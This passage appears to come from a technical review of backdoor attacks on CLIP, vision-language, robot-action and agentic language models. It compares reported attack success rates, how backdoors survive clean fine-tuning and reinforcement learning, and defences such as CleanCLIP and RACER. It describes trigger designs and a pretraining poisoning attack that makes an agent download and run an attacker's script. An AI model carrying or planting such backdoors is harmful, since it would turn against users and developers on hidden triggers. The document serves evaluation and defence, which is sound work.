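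They tested four conditions: neither trigger, the image trigger alone, the text trigger alone, and both. For each condition they calculated a score, v, which is the output's similarity to the attacker's target minus its similarity to the normal output. The contribution of the image trigger is the average of what it adds without the text trigger and what it adds with it:

image contribution = ½ [v(image) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(text)]

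The text trigger's contribution has the same form with the roles exchanged. A third quantity shows whether the triggers do more together than separately:

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

The following results are for models that saw the two triggers only together, in 5% of the training examples.

| Image trigger and text trigger | Image contribution | Text contribution | Interaction |
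|---|---|---|---|
| White box, "mignneko" | 0.0045 | 0.9532 | −0.0086 |
| Eyeglasses, "anonymous" | 0.1063 | 0.8907 | −0.2185 |
| Stop sign, "latte coffee" | 0.0048 | 1.0033 | −0.0101 |

The text trigger did nearly all the work. A negative interaction might suggest that the triggers interfere with each other, but in the eyeglasses case they are mostly redundant. Working backwards from the formulas, the eyeglasses alone moved the score by

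0.1063 + 0.2185 / 2 ≈ 0.22

and when the word was already present they added

0.1063 − 0.2185 / 2 ≈ 0.00

The image triggers did work in models trained with only an image trigger, succeeding between 60.9% and 77.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the text triggers.

In a second set of models, the text trigger still dominated even though the training data also included examples with the image trigger alone. At the 5% setting, the contributions were 0.9743 for "mignneko" and 0.0060 for the white box. The word couldn't help the model with the image-only examples, so the explanation suggested for combined triggers in VLMs, that the word leaves the model little to learn from the picture, can't fully explain this result. The researchers suggest that text produces stronger and more consistent training signals and that the model loses fine details of the picture, but they didn't test either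 idea. They also used only one editor.

The imbalance does not always occur. In visual question answering, Walmer and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by an optimised patch alone worked about as well as one that needed both a patch and a word, although a plain coloured patch did much worse.

### Testing inputs separately and together

A test with both triggers present can't show which one matters. Testing the image editor this way would suggest that its backdoor needs both the word and the white box. A developer might then try to block the backdoor by looking for white boxes in pictures, but the word alone would still activate it.

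Testing a trigger in the text and on the image side at once can also miss a backdoor that testing each separately would catch. *Under the Skin* reports such cases in its COCO experiment, where the text contained the trigger and the trigger's vectors were added on the image side. LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B refused every time with a trigger phrase in the text alone, but only 3.0% of the time with the vectors added. On Gemma-3 4B, the refusal rate for another trigger fell from 100% to 11.5%.

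Separate tests, however, miss a backdoor that actually requires both inputs. An evaluator who knows the triggers should run all four conditions used for the image editor and report the result of each. The condition with neither trigger should include ordinary pictures as well as text, because a text-only test would miss a model like InternVL-3 14B, which seemed normal until someone showed it a photograph.

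These four conditions don't cover a backdoor planted only through text, because evaluators have no image trigger to test. If they have access to the weights, they can insert the known trigger's vectors on the image side and compare the result with that of inserting an unrelated word's vectors. This quickly shows whether the backdoor responds there, but it poorly predicts how often real pictures will activate it. Across the eight models tested, real pictures worked on anywhere from none to all of the photographs. Measuring their success rate requires altered pictures and the same search on a clean model.

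## When one poisoned CLIP model is reused in different applications

A CLIP model is often used in applications that its testers didn't consider. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), developers typically put its image encoder, with the weights unchanged, into VLMs, search systems and safety-critical applications. But the original CLIP experiments in *BadEncoder* (2021) covered only classifiers.

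*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) tests five published backdoors across several applications, using a method called Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE). The paper defines "deployment exposure" as how much a backdoor shows up in a given application.

Xiang and colleagues reproduced five attacks on the same CLIP design (ViT-B/32) and then froze the weights, so retraining can't explain differences between applications. BadEncoder alters the image encoder, ContrastivePoisoning follows Carlini and Terzis, and ToxicTextCLIP uses poisoned captions. The other two attacks are both called BadCLIP, so the audit labels them by their first authors, Liang and Bai.

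The experiments used the models for zero-shot classification and as a source of image vectors for a newly trained classifier. Other experiments used the models to search a collection (retrieval), reorder a short list (reranking) and pick one candidate from a group (selection). Most tests used CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target.

### Five choices before each measurement

A classifier returns a label and a search engine returns a ranked list, so a single success rate can't cover both. For every pairing of a model and an application, DIFE therefore fixes five things in advance:

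- what the application reads: image vectors, text vectors or the similarity between the two
- where the trigger enters: a picture, a text query or a special prompt
- what counts as success: for example, the label "airplane" or an airplane at the top of the results
- the test population: which pictures, queries and candidates the score covers
- the reference condition: what the result is compared with, such as the same query without the trigger

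For classification, the score is target success, the share of test cases given the attacker's label, which is the ASR under another name. For ranked results, let r be the best position that any target item reaches in a given test case. The hit rate at K is

H@K = (test cases with r ≤ K) / (all test cases)

If an airplane appears among the first five results for 60 of 200 queries, H@5 is 0.3. Selection uses the same calculation with K = 1. Where a reference condition exists, DIFE reports

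change = score under attack − score in the reference condition

A negative change means the attack pushed the target down the list. Xiang and colleagues report the sign of the change and warn that a negative result in one application doesn't make the model safe in another.

### Why "not applicable" is not zero

Some backdoors can't be triggered in some applications, because a patch can't be added to a text query and a trigger word can't be added to the input of a classifier that reads only pictures. DIFE marks these pairings as not applicable. They make up half of the 36 cells in its main results, which cover the five backdoors and a sixth that the researchers built.

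Counting them as zeros would make every model look safer. BadEncoder has three valid results, 0.9998, 0.9996 and 0.0001, with an average of 0.67. Adding three zeros for the untestable applications would halve that to 0.33, although nobody had learned anything new about the model. (DIFE itself averages neither set, since the scores measure different things.)

A test can also mislead when the attack's target doesn't exist in the application. *BadCLIP++* (2026) compares 13 attacks on another CLIP model, with "banana" as the main target. One of its datasets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers and has no "banana" label, so the paper counts any wrong label on a triggered picture instead. This misclassification rate was 34.72% for an attack called SSBA, but the same model got about 40% of ordinary SVHN pictures wrong, so the result isn't evidence that the backdoor works. Under DIFE's rules,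 a test for the label "banana" would be classed as not applicable here.

The rule is sound, but Xiang and colleagues apply it inconsistently. They mark targeted retrieval, in which a triggered query should return a target item, as not applicable to ToxicTextCLIP. Yet that attack has a text trigger, and they use targeted retrieval elsewhere to check that their reproduction works. Evaluators should give a reason for each "not applicable" because an unexplained one can hide a missing test.

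### Near 1.0 in classification, near zero in retrieval

The table shows target success for both kinds of classification, an exposure score for retrieval, and the change in H@1 for reranking.

| Backdoor | Zero-shot classification | New classifier on image vectors | Image-text retrieval | Text reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | n/a |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 | n/a |
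| ContrastivePoisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 | n/a |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | n/a | 0.0009 | −0.025 |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 | n/a |

The first three backdoors worked almost every time in classification and almost never in retrieval, so an evaluator who tested only retrieval would have missed all three. The table supports Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that an attack's success in its own test is weak evidence of how the checkpoint behaves as a whole.

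According to DIFE, these backdoors survive where an application reads image vectors. This explanation is incomplete because zero-shot classification and retrieval both compare pictures with captions and, by DIFE's definitions, read the same similarity score.

The difference may arise because zero-shot classification ranks ten captions against one picture, while a text search ranks thousands of pictures against one query. A patched photograph of a dog might be closer to "airplane" than to "dog" and still rank below every real airplane. Alternatively, the trigger may not have been properly included in the search, since DIFE's description of this test could mean a trigger in either the image or the text, and several kinds of collection. A more informative test would be to add patched pictures to a collection and count how often they appear in searches for airplanes.

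### Swapping encoders to locate the backdoor

Xiang and colleagues also wanted to know which part of each model carries the backdoor. They combined clean and poisoned encoders in all four possible ways and ran the same test on each combination, a procedure they call a branch swap. These are the results for BadEncoder:

| Image encoder | Text encoder | Target success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.0988 |
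| Poisoned | Clean | 0.9998 |
| Clean | Poisoned | 0.0988 |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 0.9998 |

The 0.0988 is chance level, since one in ten CIFAR-10 pictures shows an airplane. The scores of 0.0971 and 0.0973 in the previous table are also chance level.

The backdoor's full effect is 0.9998 − 0.0988 = 0.9010. The share that the poisoned image encoder reproduces by itself is

(0.9998 − 0.0988) / (0.9998 − 0.0988) = 1

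and the share for the text encoder is

(0.0988 − 0.0988) / (0.9998 − 0.0988) = 0

DIFE calls the part that carries the behaviour the backdoor's effective footprint. The footprint is visual if the image encoder carries the behaviour, textual if the text encoder does, and coupled if the behaviour needs a combination, such as a trigger and a particular prompt. It is weak if no part produces a stable effect. To assign a visual or textual footprint, DIFE requires a full effect of at least 0.05 and a largest share that is above 0.70 and exceeds the next-largest by at least 0.20.

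BadEncoder's result was inevitable because the attack changes only the image encoder. Swapping encoders reveals more about Liang's BadCLIP, which trains on both images and text. Its poisoned image encoder scored 0.9993 with a clean text encoder, while its poisoned text encoder scored 0.0994 with a clean image encoder. Training on both images and text therefore doesn't guarantee that the backdoor ends up in both encoders.

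Xiang and colleagues report that the footprint correctly predicted which applications were exposed in all four cases with a clear visual or textual result. Four cases is a small sample, and the prediction is partly circular because, for the three visual backdoors, the swap with both encoders poisoned gives the same figures as the zero-shot column of the results it is meant to predict.

### The coupled and weak cases

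Bai's BadCLIP needs both a trigger in the picture and a prompt that the attacker has tuned. It worked every time with both present, but scored at chance level with only the prompt (0.1002) or only the trigger (0.0998). *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) explains that attacks of this kind are hard to find in the encoders because the attacker leaves them intact and shifts the text vectors through the prompt, while the image vectors stay largely the same.

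The score of 1.0000 in the column for a new classifier on image vectors is therefore puzzling, because an application that reads only image vectors has no prompt. Xiang and colleagues take the score as evidence that the backdoor survives such reuse. But the attack's own test, which includes the prompt, is also listed as "downstream classification" and also gives 1.0000. The two scores are probably the same measurement, in which case the result doesn't show that the backdoor works without its prompt.

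ToxicTextCLIP scored between 0.0009 and 0.0013 in the four swaps, so there was no effect to locate. Xiang and colleagues conclude that poisoned captions don't necessarily give an attacker control through the text encoder. They tried eight versions of the attack and chose the one that scored best in the attack's own test, but its triggered queries still moved the target down in reranking.

Even the best version was weak, with an H@5 of 0.215, up from 0.075 for the basic version. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original attack reached a hit rate at 1 of 92.66% with a trigger word and 98.68% with a trigger sentence, on models trained on the same source of captioned images. That measure is also stricter, because a hit must rank first rather than anywhere in the top five. Yao and colleagues trained their models from scratch on a million pairs, whereas Xiang and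 colleagues started from OpenAI's finished weights, which may have been harder to change.

The reranking test also could have shown only a small effect. A target already came first 98.5% of the time without the trigger, so the attack could add at most 1.5 percentage points. I think "weak" describes this reproduction, not ToxicTextCLIP in general. The original test used triggered text to retrieve pictures, which is very close to the kind of exposure that DIFE failed to find.

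### A different split on another CLIP model

*BadCLIP++* suggests that backdoors in the image encoder do not always survive in applications that read image vectors, so an evaluator can't assume that they will. The table gives the attack success rates (ASR) it reports for four attacks, in per cent. Both kinds of classification use ImageNet pictures, while retrieval uses COCO and counts only the top result.

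| Backdoor | Zero-shot classification | New classifier on image vectors | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 97.00 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| BadEncoder | 88.97 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 98.81 | 76.00 | 58.90 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 87.43 | 96.62 |

BadEncoder worked 99.96% of the time with a new classifier in DIFE, but 1.38% of the time here. Liang's BadCLIP scored 0.0001 in DIFE's retrieval test, but here it put a target first in 58.90% of searches and in the top ten in 95.94%, even though the retrieval models had been fine-tuned on clean data to remove the backdoor. This fine-tuning may also explain why the simple patch and BadEncoder did so badly in that column.

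The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. *BadCLIP++* used a ResNet-50 image encoder, planted the backdoors with half a million captioned web images and tested classification among 1,000 categories instead of ten. The backdoors may fail with a new classifier because a patch can make the model encode a picture much like the caption "banana" without encoding it much like photographs of bananas. Zero-shot classification uses the caption, while a new classifier learns from the photographs. However, Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoors in some of their models failed in zero-shot classification but worked with a new classifier.

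So in both studies, results in one application are a poor guide to results in another, but the studies differ on which applications are safe. DIFE's footprints describe what happened in its own models and can't yet be used to predict what other models will do.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) tested a poisoned encoder inside a VLM, which DIFE did not. It used LLaVA and a backdoor meant to ruin the model's answers. On COCO, the system's caption score with the poisoned encoder was 95.6 for ordinary pictures and 2.4 for triggered ones. With a clean encoder, it scored 91.2 on ordinary pictures. The backdoor had no target caption, so a test for a specific caption could have missed the failure.

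### A backdoor that an image-only test would pass

None of the five reproduced backdoors had a textual footprint. To study a backdoor that does, Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower, whose trigger is a string of letters in the text. Adding the trigger makes a query about automobiles behave like one about airplanes.

In the classification test, 99.1% of airplane pictures matched the automobile caption containing the trigger better than any other caption, including the ordinary one for airplanes. The paper calls this a query hijack rate of 0.991, though it is a share of pictures, not queries. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 97.97%. In the branch swap, the hijack rate was 0.991 with the poisoned text encoder and 0.001 with a clean one, regardless of which image encoder was used.

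When the researchers trained a classifier on the model's image vectors, target success was 0.0017, so this checkpoint would pass an image-only test. That result would be right for an application that uses only the image encoder, which is practically unchanged, but wrong for a search engine. DIFE's main table therefore marks image-only classification as not applicable to this backdoor, and the 0.0017 comes from a separate check.

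The effect also appeared in more natural data. Xiang and colleagues ran 200 queries about cars on 5,000 COCO images, 250 of which showed airplanes. The trigger raised the share of queries that ranked an airplane first by 52.5 percentage points. It raised the share with an airplane in the top five by 100 points, from no queries to all of them. When the queries ranked only ten candidates, including one airplane, the trigger raised the share that put the airplane first by 89 points.

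They also used the model to choose among images that a clean generator had already produced. Each of the 500 groups had six images, one of which was the target. A clean CLIP model with an ordinary query chose the target 24.8% of the time, and BadTextTower with a triggered query chose it every time. This comparison changes both the model and the query, so the 75.2-point rise may include effects of the extra training. Such effects can be large, since ContrastivePoisoning, which has no text trigger, chose the target only 11.2% of the time. Running BadTextTower on the same groups without the trigger would isolate the trigger's contribution.

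An evaluator also can't tell from the hijack rate in the classification test alone which encoder is responsible. A control model with changes only to its image encoder had the same rate of 0.991, but in reranking the trigger raised its H@1 by only 0.215, compared with 0.965 for BadTextTower.

BadTextTower fills a gap only among the five backdoors that Xiang and colleagues audited, although they present it as filling a gap in existing work. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) had already put backdoors into CLIP's text encoder to control an image generator, in *Rickrolling the Artist*. They then moved an encoder with 32 backdoors, unchanged, into a search tool for LAION-5B, a collection of billions of images. They ran one query 32 times, changing only the trigger character, and the tool returned images close to the attacker's targets. They gave examples and did not measure a success rate,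 but the examples show the same transfer from one application to another.

### Certifying a checkpoint for unknown uses

DIFE's results are evidence against giving a CLIP checkpoint a single verdict of "safe" before anyone has decided what to use it for. A defensible certificate would list the encoder, applications and triggers that the evaluator tested, and any combinations that were not applicable. If a team later turns an approved image classifier into a search engine, or trains the model further, the earlier result doesn't cover the new use or the changed model.

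Applications can use only image vectors, text vectors or the similarity between them, so testing all three is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't cover every future use. These tests would have caught BadTextTower if the evaluator knew the trigger, but they would have missed Bai's BadCLIP without the attacker's prompt. The conflicting results for new classifiers also show that two applications can use the same vectors and differ greatly in how exposed they are to the backdoor.

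Whether a test reveals the backdoor also depends on the collection being searched. A poisoned search engine can only promote a target that is in the collection, so a test on a collection without airplanes would not reveal BadTextTower's backdoor. An evaluator who doesn't know the target can't be sure of including it.

It may be easier to limit how the model is used. An organisation that needs only image vectors can discard the text encoder, which removes any backdoor that depends on it. If the checkpoint is a modified version of a public model, the organisation could also replace one encoder with the trusted original. This branch swap reduced BadEncoder to chance level and BadTextTower to 0.001. But it would also lose any improvements the modification had made to that encoder, and a model trained from scratch may have no compatible original.

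A trusted original also allows a comparison that doesn't require the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, measured how far a poisoned text encoder had moved the vectors of ordinary prompts:

drift = 1 − (cosine similarity between the clean and poisoned vectors)

A backdoor that produced black-and-white pictures made prompts about that style drift 9.43 times as much on average as unrelated prompts, even without the trigger. For a backdoor about dogs, the ratio was only 1.50. Chen and Zhu argue that average scores on general datasets hide this damage because few of the prompts concern the target. Evaluators still have to guess the target to know which prompts to check, and legitimate fine-tuning can also move some vectors more than others.

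Detectors are also limited in scope. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), for example, inspects a suspect image encoder and its input image, so it could not find a trigger that enters through text.

DIFE's evidence comes mostly from CIFAR-10 and a single CLIP design. The main classification scores hardly varied across three training runs, but that consistency isn't evidence about other designs, as the contrast with *BadCLIP++* shows. All the tests also used triggers and targets that Xiang and colleagues knew in advance.

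## When the model is trained further on clean data

The applications that Xiang and colleagues tested used a CLIP model with its weights unchanged. Many users instead fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data first. If those data are clean, the extra training sometimes erases a backdoor, but some backdoors have survived almost intact, and a few worked better afterward.

### Why clean data may leave a backdoor alone

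The expectation comes from how neural networks forget. Training on a new task changes weights that older tasks relied on, so performance on the older tasks tends to fall unless the new data include examples of them. A user's clean data don't include the trigger, so further training doesn't reinforce the model's response to it.

But the model doesn't get any examples of ignoring the trigger either. Let L be its average error on the clean data, and let B measure how strongly it shows the target behaviour on triggered inputs. Write ∇L and ∇B for the lists of how much each quantity changes with each weight. A small training step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L, which changes B by about

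ΔB ≈ −η (∇L · ∇B)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. If ordinary and triggered behaviour depend on different weights, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If the product is positive, the backdoor fades as a side effect of the training, and if it is negative, clean training strengthens it. A well-made backdoored model also does well on ordinary inputs from the start, so there may be little error to correct and little reason for the weights to move.

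### Early results with CLIP

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on 3 million captioned images, of which 1,500 were poisoned with the target "banana". They compared three kinds of clean fine-tuning. The first was ordinary CLIP training on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs from the same collection. The second, CleanCLIP, used the same pairs but also trained the model to match each image with an altered copy and each caption with a reworded copy. The third trained the image encoder as a classifier on 50,000 labelled photographs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

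| Trigger | Before | Ordinary CLIP training | CleanCLIP | Labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94 | 99.80 | 10.46 | 0.00 |
| Blended picture | 99.45 | 99.00 | 9.80 | 0.00 |
| Slight warping | 99.17 | 98.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Patch, with truthful captions | 83.58 | 70.12 | 11.08 | 0.17 |

Ordinary CLIP training hardly affected three of the four backdoors. According to Bansal and colleagues, the backdoor is a learned link between the trigger and the caption, and matching images with altered copies of themselves, as CleanCLIP does, makes the encoder attend to the rest of the picture again. Their measurements support this. In the model with the blended trigger, a picture and its triggered version had a similarity of about 0.19, compared with 0.80 in a clean model. CleanCLIP raised the similarity to about 0.72.

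The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret, because training a classifier changes the application as well as the weights. A backdoor can fail in a new application even when the encoder stays the same, so part of the drop may not be due to forgetting. The encoder did change, since the similarity rose to about 0.65, but separating the two effects would require training a new classifier on the original encoder.

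The amount and source of the clean data also mattered. CleanCLIP left the patch working 50.32% of the time when it used 50,000 pairs instead of 100,000. With 100,000 pairs from COCO, the patch worked 29.31% of the time and the blended picture never worked. With the same number from SBU Captions, the patch worked 2.50% of the time and the blended picture 19.74%. A dataset that removes one backdoor may therefore not remove another.

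Later attacks are harder to remove. *BadCLIP++* reports a backdoor in CLIP whose attack success rate stayed above 99.90% against 19 defences, including fine-tuning on clean data.

### Fine-tuned vision-language models

Results for VLMs vary just as much. In *Not All Tokens Are Equal*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) planted 36 backdoors in three VLMs, using six triggers and two target behaviours. As a baseline for their repair method, they fine-tuned each model on 100 clean examples. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after this training.

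| Trigger and target | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, injected text | 90.8 → 9.2 | 97.6 → 1.6 | 97.2 → 97.6 |
| Patch, refusal | 100.0 → 98.8 | 82.4 → 39.6 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
| Word, injected text | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Word, refusal | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

Fine-tuning on clean data almost eliminated the backdoor with the same patch and target in Qwen2-VL but did not weaken it in Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA, fine-tuning removed most of the patch's effect when the target was injected text, but almost none when it was a refusal. All triggers that included text still had success rates of at least 98.0% after fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding in *BackdoorVLM* that models learn text triggers more readily than patches.

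Many users would have far more than one hundred examples, so these results don't show what a long fine-tuning run would do. However, they show that removing a backdoor once is little evidence that fine-tuning will work for another model or target.

### Robots that users fine-tune

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Users commonly fine-tune such a model for their own robot and tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who tampers with the model before releasing it and can't influence what users do with it afterwards. The attack, called INFUSE, used an everyday object in the robot's view, such as a blue mug, as its trigger.

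To test it, the researchers first fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean demonstrations, as a user would. They then had the robot attempt its tasks with and without the trigger object. They also ran a normal model under both conditions to check that the object itself didn't make the tasks much harder. In the LIBERO simulator, the object reduced the normal model's success rate by at most 1.9 percentage points on any group of tasks.

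They put an earlier attack, BadVLA, through the same procedure. These are the success rates after clean fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Setting | Model | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO simulator | OpenVLA-7B | 95.3 | 31.7 |
| LIBERO simulator | π0.5 | 85.9 | 45.2 |
| SimplerEnv simulator | SpatialVLA-4B | 91.7 | 39.4 |
| Real robot arm | OpenVLA | 79.8 | 36.6 |

Without the trigger, the OpenVLA model backdoored with INFUSE completed 95.0% of its LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.4% for the normal model. A user who checked only ordinary performance would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

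The ASR has an unusual definition here. Let S be the attacked model's rate of completing tasks and N the normal model's. Then, up to a maximum of 100%,

ASR = (1 − S_with trigger / N_with trigger) × (S_without trigger / N_without trigger)

ASR therefore measures lost task success, and any failure counts, whether or not the robot makes the movement the attacker wanted. A high ASR can also correspond to a fairly small absolute change. The normal model completed only 29.3% of the real-world tasks. The model with INFUSE completed 28.3% without the trigger and an average of about 5.3% across the three tasks with it, so the 79.8% ASR corresponds to a loss of 23 percentage points.

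An advantage of this definition is that it would still count a backdoor whose effect had changed. In an example that Zhou and colleagues plotted, fine-tuning partly corrected the arm's movement, but the arm still strayed from its normal path. A test for only the attacker's original movement might have missed this.

BadVLA's results are evidence that clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor considerably. But BadVLA assumed an attacker who could influence the user's fine-tuning, and this test removed that influence. Even after clean fine-tuning, the trigger still cut the BadVLA model's success rate from 92.4% to 54.0% on one group of LIBERO tasks.

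How well the backdoor survived depended heavily on how the researchers planted it. Two other versions of their attack had average success rates of 42.2% and 10.8% after the same fine-tuning, compared with 95.3% for INFUSE. Someone who downloads a model doesn't know which kind of backdoor it might contain, so it's little reassurance that an ordinary attack fails after fine-tuning.

### From pretraining to a finished agent

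A language model usually goes through several rounds of training before its developer releases it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues, mainly from Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, tested whether a backdoor from the first round could survive the others. They worked only with text, so applying their results to multimodal models is an inference, but it is reasonable to consider because developers build VLMs on language models trained in much the same way.

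The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data for instruction tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The finished models were agents that issue commands on a computer, and the backdoor was meant to make them download and run an attacker's script.

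One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the other was a rare string of characters. The researchers gave each model about 1,000 triggered requests and sampled 32 answers to each. They counted a request as successful if any of the 32 answers contained the attacker's command. The table shows the percentage of path-trigger requests that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

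| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |

Clean instruction tuning raised the backdoor's success rate at every model size. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained models not yet having learned the conversation format used in the test. On this account, the models had already learned the association, and clean training taught them how to act on it. An evaluator who tested the 1.7-billion-parameter model straight after pretraining would have found the backdoor almost inactive.

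The backdoor did not always survive so well. In the finished 4-billion-parameter model, the rare string succeeded on only 10.5% of requests. With a different style of poisoned document, the rates at that size were 3.2% for the path and 0.0% for the rare string. Across training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate for the path trigger ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining, but the final rates were all between 87.9% and 96.7%.

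After the clean training, the backdoored models never issued the attacker's command in response to a separate set of 300 ordinary requests. They issued it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string requests with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never issued it, even when the trigger was present.

The path trigger lacks an equally close control. Its test used requests to set up software, and the study doesn't report results for the same requests with a different path. The researchers excluded requests to download or install software from the rare-string test because these might activate the backdoor by themselves. Some of the 92.7% may therefore be a response to the kind of request rather than to the company's name.

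### One answer or 32

The 92.7% also depends on drawing 32 answers. Suppose that every request had the same chance p of producing the command in a single answer. Then

1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927

which gives p ≈ 0.08. Under that assumption, one answer to a given request would miss the backdoor about 92% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also measured the rate per answer, which was 50.9%, so the assumption is wrong. Both figures can be correct because some requests produce the command in most answers, while others rarely or never do. No simple formula converts the success rate over 32 answers into a rate per answer, so a study needs to report both.

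The rare string is a better example of what a single answer misses. It succeeded on 10.5% of requests over 32 answers, but in only 1.8% of individual answers. Requests that never worked add nothing to the second figure, so the average rate among those that worked at least once was

1.8 / 10.5 ≈ 17%

Even on these requests, a single answer would miss the backdoor about five times in six.

Now suppose an evaluator has the right trigger and 50 requests to put it in. With one answer to each, the chance of seeing nothing is

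(1 − 0.018)^50 ≈ 40%

With 32 answers to each of 50 requests, the probability is (1 − 0.105)^50, or about 0.4%. An evaluator with enough requests would do better still to collect one answer to each of 1,600 different requests, since repeating a request that never activates the backdoor doesn't help detect it.

### Clean training that strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the backdoors in that study, but it can make others much stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) started with two text models that showed a hidden behaviour at most 0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning on clean data, the models showed it 40% to 98% of the time on inputs like those in training, and 13% to 30% of the time on other inputs. The hidden behaviour happened to earn higher rewards, so the training reinforced it,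 which corresponds to a negative product in the earlier formula.

The change was sudden. The success rate of one of the models, Qwen3-8B, stayed at exactly 0% on its training inputs for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. In a version with a trigger, the model's success rate on new triggered inputs rose from about 1% to about 30%, and it never showed the behaviour without the trigger.

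These conditions favoured the attacker, who had to keep a server running throughout training for the behaviour to earn its reward. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a lower poisoning rate, reinforcement learning did not amplify the backdoor. The results show that a near-zero test result can't be treated as permanent, but they don't show that clean training generally strengthens backdoors.

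### Methods that repair a model

Some methods remove backdoors much more reliably than ordinary fine-tuning. The one that Wei and colleagues developed, RACER, needs 100 clean examples and access to the weights, but not the trigger. It relies on their observation that, when a backdoor activates, the model's internal vectors change direction unusually sharply between its later layers. For a token whose vector is h at one layer and h′ at the next, they measure

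inconsistency = 1 − (cosine similarity between h and h′)

Image triggers produce unusual values mainly among the image tokens, and text triggers mainly among the text tokens. RACER therefore averages the two groups separately, so that several hundred image tokens don't outweigh a few dozen words.

RACER alternates between two steps to repair the model. It first searches for a small change to the input vectors that makes the inconsistency as large as possible. This change substitutes for the unknown trigger. RACER then adjusts the weights to keep the inconsistency low despite the change, while training on the correct answers to the clean examples so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

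Further training on clean data cut the average attack success rate (ASR) across the 36 backdoors from 98.6% to 1.1%, and 32 of them fell to 0%. Each backdoor was tested on 250 triggered inputs, so for those at 0%, we can be 95% confident that the true rate on inputs of that kind is below about 1.2%. The most persistent backdoor, which used a blended picture as its trigger to make LLaVA add the attacker's text, still worked 20.4% of the time.

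RACER's repair modestly lowered question-answering accuracy, by 2.5 or 2.6 points, on three models that had no backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples raised accuracy slightly, so RACER's models scored 3.0 to 4.8 points below the fine-tuned models, which are the fairer comparison.

A more serious concern is that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so couldn't use it to choose RACER's settings for a new model. RACER gives text tokens three or four times the weight of image tokens, depending on the model. With equal weights, refusal backdoors still worked 48.7% to 83.5% of the time on average. Wei and colleagues justify the heavier text weights by their results on these same backdoors. The six attacks were also standard ones, not designed to survive repair.

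In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) try to make fine-tuning CLIP more efficient by focusing on the affected labels. They look for these labels by checking CLIP's output against a separate model that locates objects in pictures. If CLIP labels a picture "umbrella" and the other model can't find one, "umbrella" may be the attacker's target. They then choose clean training pairs with more weight on the affected labels and fine-tune as in CleanCLIP.

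Hossain and colleagues' method reduced the attack success rate from 94.60% to 13.87% in a CLIP model originally trained on 400 million pairs, and from 99.94% to 9.70% in one trained on 3 million. They list 17.00% and 10.60% for CleanCLIP, so the gains are small. The comparison may also mix results from different backdoors. For the larger model, their figures for the poisoned version and for CleanCLIP are identical to those that Bansal and colleagues published for a backdoor with the target "banana", but their own target was "umbrella". Both methods used 250,000 clean pairs for the larger model and 100,000 for the smaller one, so these results don't show that the newer method needs less data. Its detection test also used pictures that already carried the trigger, which a defender may not have.

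A remaining ASR of 13.87% is also enough for a patient attacker. If each picture has an independent chance of working, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1387)^10 ≈ 78%

### When to repeat a test

A backdoor test result applies only to the weights tested, so the evaluator should repeat the test after every stage that changes them. For a typical model, these stages are pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, plus any fine-tuning by a user or attempt at repair. The evaluator should also test at intervals during a long reinforcement-learning run, since Qwen3-8B went from showing no sign of the behaviour to showing it almost every time within about 150 steps.

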